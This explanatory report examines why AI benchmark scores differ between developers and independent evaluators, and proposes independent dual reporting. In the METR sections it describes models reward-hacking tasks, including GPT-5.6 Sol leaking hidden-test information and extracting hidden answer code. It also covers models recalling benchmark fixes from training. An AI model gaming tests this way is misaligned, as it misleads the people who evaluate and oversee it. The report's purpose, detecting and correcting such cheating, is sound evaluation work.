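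It is less clear how much each cause contributed. The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all 180, and o3 failed all the other 110, the same model in the same set-up would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the model version, the harness and the computing budget. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of these three, because OpenAI released a different model from the one it had tested in December.

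OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched the one Epoch AI later obtained. A careful reader could have seen that o3's score varied with the set-up, but the 25% figure got the most attention.

Epoch AI was not a complete outsider, because OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not at first explain the agreement on who owned the problems and who could see them. This gave readers reason to suspect that Epoch AI would favour OpenAI, but Epoch AI published the lower score.

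Models have since saturated even FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the dispute no longer matters for judging what AI can do in mathematics. It remains a clear example of readers applying a developer's score for one version of a model to a different version.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes. Meta had submitted an experimental variant tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned. The version whose weights Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

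A drop of 30 places does not show how much worse people found the released model. On the Elo scale described earlier, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. If many models have similar ratings, a moderate difference in how often people prefer a model's answers can move it many places.

Meta denied that it had trained the model on test questions. Some people had also failed to reproduce the company's results on other tests, and Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed this to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. This is plausible for some tests, since Epoch AI found that one model's GPQA score could differ by 40 points between hosts. It doesn't explain the LMArena result, because the two entries were different models.

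In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun had worked at Meta for more than a decade and was well placed to hear what had happened. But The Decoder notes that he was leaving to launch a start-up and criticised the company's AI operation more broadly, so his account is not neutral. The LMArena case supports his account for one benchmark, but Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond was too imprecise to confirm or refute it for that test.

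If a developer's table reports the score of whichever variant did best on each benchmark, each score may be accurate, but no single model achieves them all. A customer who downloads Maverick gets one set of weights. If the developer has released the weights, an independent evaluator can detect the problem by running them on every test in the table.

### Epoch AI's revised SWE-bench set-up

Independent scores can also understate what a model can do. Epoch AI revised its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, and many of its scores rose although the models had not changed.

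The revision showed that part of the gap between developers' scores and Epoch AI's came from Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI had under-elicited the models, although it had no commercial reason to make them look weak. A reader who compared the scores in 2025, before the revision, might have concluded that the developers were exaggerating.

A score can rise after a revision because elicitation improved or because a looser set-up made the answer easier for the model to find. The second explanation is less likely here because Epoch AI blocks the usual ways of finding the human-written fix.

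Epoch AI plans to link each run to the exact revision of the code that produced it. This would help readers tell whether a new score is higher because the model is better or because the test software changed. Without that link, a chart that mixes old and new runs could make a software change look like progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is based on how long tasks take a person, as in AISI's cybersecurity tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It relies on estimates for some tasks.

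It then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of success, the curve can be written as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log *h* − log *t*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. If *β* is 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a task that takes a person 1 hour.

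The curve does not show the large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR chooses a harness for each model from a small set that includes a simple loop called ReAct and the developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex. To choose, it tries the model on a small development set, where it also fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. METR keeps the procedure the same but lets the settings vary, so a gap between two models may partly reflect their harnesses. After the runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and searches for *reward hacking*, in which a model gains credit through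 a shortcut instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one.

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1. The new version has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them are estimated to take 8 hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). For only 5 of those 31 did METR have times from people who had actually done the task. METR also removed or rewrote some tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to reward-hack. It switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect.

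These changes raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models also made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

METR separated the effects of the new tasks and the new software for some models. These are its estimates of o3's 50% horizon.

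| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 minutes under Inspect. Changing the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. All four estimates have wide error margins. METR also compared the results task by task. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Like Epoch AI's revision, this suggests that testing software can lower some models' scores more than others'. METR attributes most of the overall change between versions to the new tasks and to chance.

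An independent evaluator can also overestimate a model. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which limits extreme results when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

### GPT-5.4 and successes by reward hacking

METR added GPT-5.4 to its results on 10 April 2026. Smith, writing for the news site gentic.news, reports a time horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts reward hacking as failure. Counting it as success gave about 13 hours. Both figures appear to come from the same runs, rather than one being a later correction of the other. The model, harness and budget were the same, so the whole gap comes from the scoring rule.

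Counting even a modest number of cheating runs as successes rather than failures can more than double a time horizon. Suppose a model solves 40% of 12-hour tasks without cheating, solves another 20% by cheating and fails the rest, and that *β* is 1 and these results alone determine the curve. The horizon is then 12 hours multiplied by the odds of success. If the cheating runs count as failures, the odds are 40 to 60 and the horizon is 8 hours. If they count as successes, the odds are 60 to 40 and the horizon is 18 hours. If METR discards them, the odds are even and the horizon is 12 hours. With a flatter curve, the difference would be larger.

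METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
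|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | – | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 13 hours | Over 270 hours | – |

Each rule makes a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but Cursor's experiment suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the tasks for which it looked up the fix. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have done every such task honestly, which is even less plausible. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative.

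METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the leading models, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied on the developer's figures to interpret its own. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

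The best way to settle such a case would be to remove the shortcut from the tasks and run them again. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators with the same scoring rule could therefore get different horizons if one explicitly forbids a shortcut and the other assumes the model will infer that it is forbidden.

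The standard figure is not a strict lower bound, because any cheating run that reviewers miss counts as an honest success and raises the horizon. If a developer publishes only the percentage of tasks passed, readers cannot make either correction.

The newest models may need less correction for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Moonshot AI, had rates in double figures. Testers cannot drop the correction from comparisons, because it could change one model's score substantially even if it barely affects another's.

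### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

Part of the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a shortage of long tasks rather than from cheating. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours.

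The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about the ratio between GPT-5.4's two figures. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about any one model's exact horizon, unless the people timed on the harder tasks were systematically faster or slower workers. ErnestScribbler could not test that possibility.

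Equal ratios between horizons do not always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

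METR has responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research, and argues that these are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, which require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

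Such tasks probably leave less room for exploiting a hidden test, since a researcher reads the result of the first one. But they are harder to standardise, because two groups of researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, while a program applies the same tests to every repair.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A developer and an independent evaluator can also agree on a wrong score because they use the same faulty test. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct repairs, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

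OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, then keeping 500 that were supposed to be free of such faults. In the six months to early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

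| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra functions the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem of the first type comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model can fix the fault correctly and still fail because it chose a different name. In a problem of the second type, from sympy, the original human fix addressed three bugs. The description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three.

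The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and problems with impossible tests are bound to be common among those. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 problems. The selection would have missed most tests that are too lenient, because o3 would probably have consistently passed tests that accept incomplete repairs.

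Models passed some of the 82 faulty problems. If they couldn't pass any, and the other 418 problems were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would be close to that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one problem from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later Django version.

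*Contamination* of this kind makes the faults harder to correct for. Suppose two models each pass 404 of the 500 problems, a score of 80.8%. The first passes none of the faulty problems, so it has solved 96.7% of the sound ones. The second passes 31 faulty problems from memory, so it has solved only 89.2% of the sound ones and is weaker at programming, despite the identical score.

To check how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced wording from the task description, the corrected line of code and its exact line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks. The reproduced details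 are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but they do not show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for abandoning the benchmark, since Anthropic had reported the 80.9% score for Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code, and they include evidence against its own model.

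A developer and an independent evaluator can get the same score despite both faults. They run the same tests, so they mark the same correct repairs as wrong, and they test a model with the same memorised training data. Reproducing the developer's score exactly confirms that the developer ran the benchmark properly, but doesn't show whether the benchmark measures programming ability. Developers changed their SWE-bench settings from one release to the next, but no choice of prompt or harness repairs a faulty test. Someone has to read the problems and the rejected answers to find the faults.

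OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the second audit, describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

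This audit looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones. The agents found that 4.1% of all tasks had tests that could accept incomplete repairs, and in 9.4% of tasks this was the fault the engineers reported most often. Scores on the benchmark are therefore wrong in both directions, and the errors do not necessarily cancel.

The best model had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even the agents' lower count of broken tasks left only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Only about 30 of the broken tasks on that count had lenient tests, so the model probably passed some of the others by guessing well, remembering the answer or looking it up. A fix copied from the web, as in many of the runs that Cursor audited, meets even requirements that the task description never mentions.

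## Proposals and rules for publishing both figures

When a developer's score differs from an independent one, readers can rarely tell how much of the gap comes from the settings. Under one proposal, an outside body would run each new model twice, once with the developer's harness and settings and once in a standard set-up, and publish both scores. METR and Apollo Research already test some models before release, mainly for safety. The proposal would extend outside testing to every benchmark score in a launch announcement.

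### From submission to publication

At least a week before release, the developer gives the outside body access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through a programming interface. The developer lists the benchmarks it wants to report and supplies its own harness and tools if it wants a score with them. The body runs both the standard set-up and the developer's, and publishes the results on launch day. Because the body commits in advance to publishing, the developer cannot drop a benchmark after seeing a disappointing score. It could still avoid benchmarks on which it expects to do badly, unless the body also required a core set.

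In the earlier two-by-two example, the outside body would publish 70 for the developer's settings and 61 for standard ones. The same staff would have run both tests on the same tasks, so the 9-point difference would reflect the settings and chance. Readers could also compare the 70 with any score the developer had published.

The checkpoint may differ from the model that customers receive, as happened with o3. An outside body with only interface access cannot inspect the weights, but it can repeat part of the test after launch. With one run on the same 200 tasks before and after release, the standard error of the difference is at most about 5 points, so the comparison would usually reveal a 15-point drop but not a 3-point one.

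A week is probably enough to run settings already chosen, but not to search for better ones. The fictional developer in STREAM's example spent eight weeks on elicitation. Two scores produced in a week would therefore be more suitable for comparing coding ability than for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Until such bodies exist, developers could agree on common settings for public benchmarks and issue a joint report that also covers their older models. They may have little reason to, since each benefits from choosing its own settings. But once one company accepts outside testing, its competitors have to explain why they don't, and large customers could make testing a condition of a contract. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, relies on similar pressure. Carmakers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo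 earned it five months later. The pressure may be weaker for AI, because customers can try a model on their own work, while car buyers can't run their own crash tests.

### Codex as a baseline

OpenAI asks people who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding product, and calls this a "common floor". It reasons that customers are likely to use the models through Codex, so a test through a bare model interface could miss abilities those customers would see.

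The floor is a minimum requirement for the test, not the lowest score the model might get. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra did not score highest with Codex on any of the three benchmarks, so an evaluator who runs only Codex can under-elicit OpenAI's own models.

Codex is a reasonable choice for the developer's figure when the model comes from OpenAI, but it is harder to justify as the standard set-up for every company's models. In the earlier notation for harness experiments, a harness *h* is neutral between two models if *c*_1h = *c*_2h, meaning that the pairing adds as much to one model's score as to the other's. Testers can estimate these effects only by running the same models in several harnesses. The evidence on Codex is mixed. In Codex, MiniMax M3 did better than three other models on one benchmark, but most of its attempts on another did not end properly.

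OpenAI also decides how Codex changes, and could adapt it to each new OpenAI model. Because the command-line version is open source, an evaluator can inspect the code and use the same version for every model. Keeping one version prevents OpenAI from altering the test midway, but it doesn't make the harness neutral. A harness such as mini-SWE-agent, which comes from an organisation that sells no models, avoids the conflict of interest, though it may not be neutral either. Codex would be more acceptable as one of several shared harnesses than as the only one.

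Anthropic did partial dual reporting on Terminal-Bench 2.0, disclosing GPT-5.2-Codex's scores in both Codex CLI and Terminus-2. A full report would also need a score for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

### Two precedents from computer hardware

Computer makers have published paired results for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes many of them, maintains SPEC CPU 2017, a set of 43 programs that measures how fast a computer handles demanding work. In its speed tests, each program's result is the time a reference machine takes divided by the time the tested machine takes, and the overall score is the geometric mean:

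score = (*r*_1 × *r*_2 × … × *r*_n)^(1/*n*), where *r*_i = reference time / measured time.

The result also depends on the compiler, which turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor. For the *base* result, the tester must use the same compiler options, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the *peak* result, the tester may choose different options for each program. They may also run a program on training data, record which parts of the code it uses most, and compile it again to make those parts faster. The timed run uses different data, much as an AI protocol keeps its tuning and evaluation sets separate. Every SPEC CPU report must include the base result, while the peak result is optional.

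MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. In its benchmark for running models, the *closed* division requires a model equivalent to the reference model, forbids retraining and sets a minimum accuracy. The *open* division allows a different or retrained model, and the submitter reports the accuracy achieved. A company does not have to enter both divisions.

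| Benchmark | Stricter result | Looser result | Must a company report both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2017 | Base: same compiler options for all programs in one language | Peak: options may differ for each program | No, but base is compulsory |
| MLPerf, running models | Closed: equivalent model, no retraining, minimum accuracy | Open: other models and retraining allowed | No |

SPEC is the closer precedent for publishing two figures, but its base figure doesn't come from a standard set-up in the sense used for AI. Each computer maker chooses its own compiler and options, and the base rule only stops it from tuning them separately for each program. The AI equivalent would be to require each developer to choose one harness, prompt and budget for a whole group of benchmarks. That would have ruled out the different reasoning budgets behind Claude Opus 4.5's scores in Anthropic's summary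 table.

MLPerf's closed division holds the AI model constant across companies to compare the hardware and software that run it. An AI capability evaluation compares the models themselves, so the division offers no guidance on which harness would be fair to two different models.

Both hardware benchmarks also measure speed on tasks where the acceptable result is known. A computer that produces a wrong answer in SPEC CPU does not get a valid score, however fast it is. In an AI evaluation, the settings can determine whether the answer is right, and changing the harness may add an ability, such as recovering from an error, rather than speed up the same work. Companies also usually run the hardware tests themselves and submit the results for review, while under the AI proposal an outsider would run the tests.

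Companies can optimise for a familiar test even in a strict category. In early 2024, SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published CPU results because Intel's compiler had sped up one benchmark program using prior knowledge of its code and data. The improvement had little use outside the benchmark. AI developers could similarly train a model to do well in a standard harness without making it much better elsewhere.

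### What current rules require

No rule discussed here sets a prompt, harness or token budget for AI evaluations, or requires developers to publish a second score. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers elicitation most extensively. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

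Under Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories should use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. They can, for example, change the computing budget, harness and tools, improve prompts or train the model further. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant malicious users could realistically carry out. They must also match the conditions of the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools.

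These two requirements could lead a developer to test more than one set-up. A criminal group might use a custom harness and a large budget, while ordinary customers use the developer's product. The developer could test both set-ups to satisfy the appendix, but it would not have to publish the results side by side. Neither result would be a standardised score, because another company could choose different settings for its own attackers and customers.

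Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, which includes being reproducible. Someone who repeats a test with the same data, code and conditions should get consistent results. This gives developers a reason to record their settings, but not to use the same settings as their competitors. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator.

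California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary has to give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law lets developers choose their elicitation method. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

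New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and appear to have dropped this record-keeping requirement. The records would have helped an outside body reproduce the developer's figure, but not obtain a standard one.

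Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside scrutiny by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit need not include a new test of the model. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little elicitation could do little and still pass. Published frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

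Developers have also made voluntary commitments. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies in a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

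### The planned standards authority and NIST's blind tests

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could turn such commitments into a testing procedure. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out its enforcement powers.

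ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they were also still considering whether the authority should test models itself. If the authority only certified auditors, it could require them to publish both figures, but it would need some way to ensure that they all used the same standard set-up.

A government programme, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), already does part of this work by letting developers submit models for voluntary testing on data they have not seen. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), it started in July 2026 with three tests (described in NIST's *AITE Overview*) and results from one model. The programme is in the first of four phases and will accept only a few more models and tests during this phase.

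| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking of variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which depends on the errors made |

All three take text and images as input and require text output, so the harness probably matters less than it would for an agent. Every model gets the same data, measures and scoring. The public results will name the model and give its scores with their uncertainty. The road map does not list the prompt, harness or token budget among the published details, and it does not provide for a second score in the developer's set-up.

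Hidden data reduces contamination but does not show whether a model was well elicited. The small number of tasks also limits what the results can show, and NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new tasks.

### The search for expert agreement

A standard set-up will be more credible if people outside the large developers helped to choose it. Evals-consensus, described in *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), is a preregistered attempt to find out which evaluation practices experts support. Its participants come from government, universities, industry and evaluation organisations. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider their own over several rounds. This reduces the influence of the most senior or forceful participants, though the result still depends on whom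 the organisers invite.

Reuel and colleagues used a systematic review of evaluation practices as input to a Delphi exercise, apparently the one already mentioned. They acknowledge that focusing on highly cited work may under-represent newer or less prominent views. The review's list of practices could therefore favour methods that suited older question-and-answer tests.

According to UK AISI, members of the International Network agreed at their San Diego meeting that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as models, but did not agree on how. A score in the developer's harness describes a system, while a shared harness is used to try to compare models. Publishing both scores would let testers proceed without first settling which matters more.

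### Cost and outdated harnesses

Running every test under two set-ups roughly doubles the computing cost. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the body runs each task five times, at $10 a run. One set-up then costs $25,000 and two cost $50,000, so using both set-ups on ten such benchmarks would cost $500,000. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a university or a small company might not be able to.

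The outside body could save money by running the second set-up on a sample of tasks. In Liu and Han's experiment, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks. At that rate, a paired comparison on 150 tasks with one run each has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 1.6 points on all 500. The 150-task sample would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of the settings but not a 2-point one. Shared funding could cover smaller developers' costs.

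A standard harness also goes out of date, for example if it lacks the compaction that newer models rely on in long tasks. Freezing it for years would keep scores comparable but make them less and less informative about what the models can do.

The outside body can update the harness if it numbers each version and, as METR did, reruns some older models in the new one. This requires continued access to older models, which developers often withdraw. If newer models from several companies all score much higher in their developers' harnesses than in the standard one, the standard one probably needs revision.

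### Optimising for a known test

Developers would know the standard harness in advance and could train their models to use it. This would not always distort the score, because a model that learns to handle errors better in one harness may also handle them better in others. But if the training teaches only the harness's formats, the standard score rises without the model becoming more useful to customers.

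Evaluators can publish the harness and keep the tasks secret. Scale AI's DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with NIST's AI centre, uses unpublished data because models tend to "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as a Scale executive told FedScoop. A developer could still train a model on the published harness. To detect this, the outside body could also run a sample of tasks in an unannounced harness. A model that scores 75% in the standard harness and 55% in the unannounced one may be overfitted to the standard one, although an ordinary mismatch between model and harness could have the same effect. Testing a competitor's model in both harnesses would help to distinguish these explanations.

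Test questions are hard to keep secret when a developer hosts the model, because they pass through its servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments so that the evaluator doesn't have to reveal the prompts or the developer the model's weights. Such a system could protect the tasks in both of a model's tests, but the evaluator would still need to read transcripts to look for reward hacking and faults.

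### Access, independence and control

An outside body depends on the developer's help to run the developer's set-up. A company can give friendly evaluators earlier or deeper access, and can choose which of their findings to feature in its system card. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that this leads people to suspect evaluators of collaborating with the company, even when the results look alarming, because alarming results can also advertise a model's abilities.

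Readers often lack the information to judge this. Most evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* (2025) left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, has responded with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

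In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Such access makes better elicitation possible, but evaluators also need the freedom to publish unwelcome results. A contract signed before testing starts could guarantee both the access and the freedom to publish, and limit the developer's review of the report to factual errors and security risks. If the developer then helped to improve its own figure, the evaluator could also publish the score from before that help.

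Control over the standard is a larger problem, because a company that helps choose the shared harness can favour one that suits its own models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the standards body, expects industry to provide most of its funding, since large-scale tests require expensive staff and computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere has since signed the Paris call, which fits that position.

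The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is itself overseen by a government agency. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The plan therefore differs most from FINRA in its lack of government oversight, which is the point that worries Gomez.

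The dual-reporting proposal offers stronger protection. It calls for non-profit testing bodies that get money from developers, governments and donors, depend on no single funder, and give no board seats to the companies they test. Smaller developers would also need a say in the choice of harness. If the testing body published the harness's code and ran a few models in alternative harnesses each year, a company like Cohere could check whether the standard one put its models at a disadvantage.
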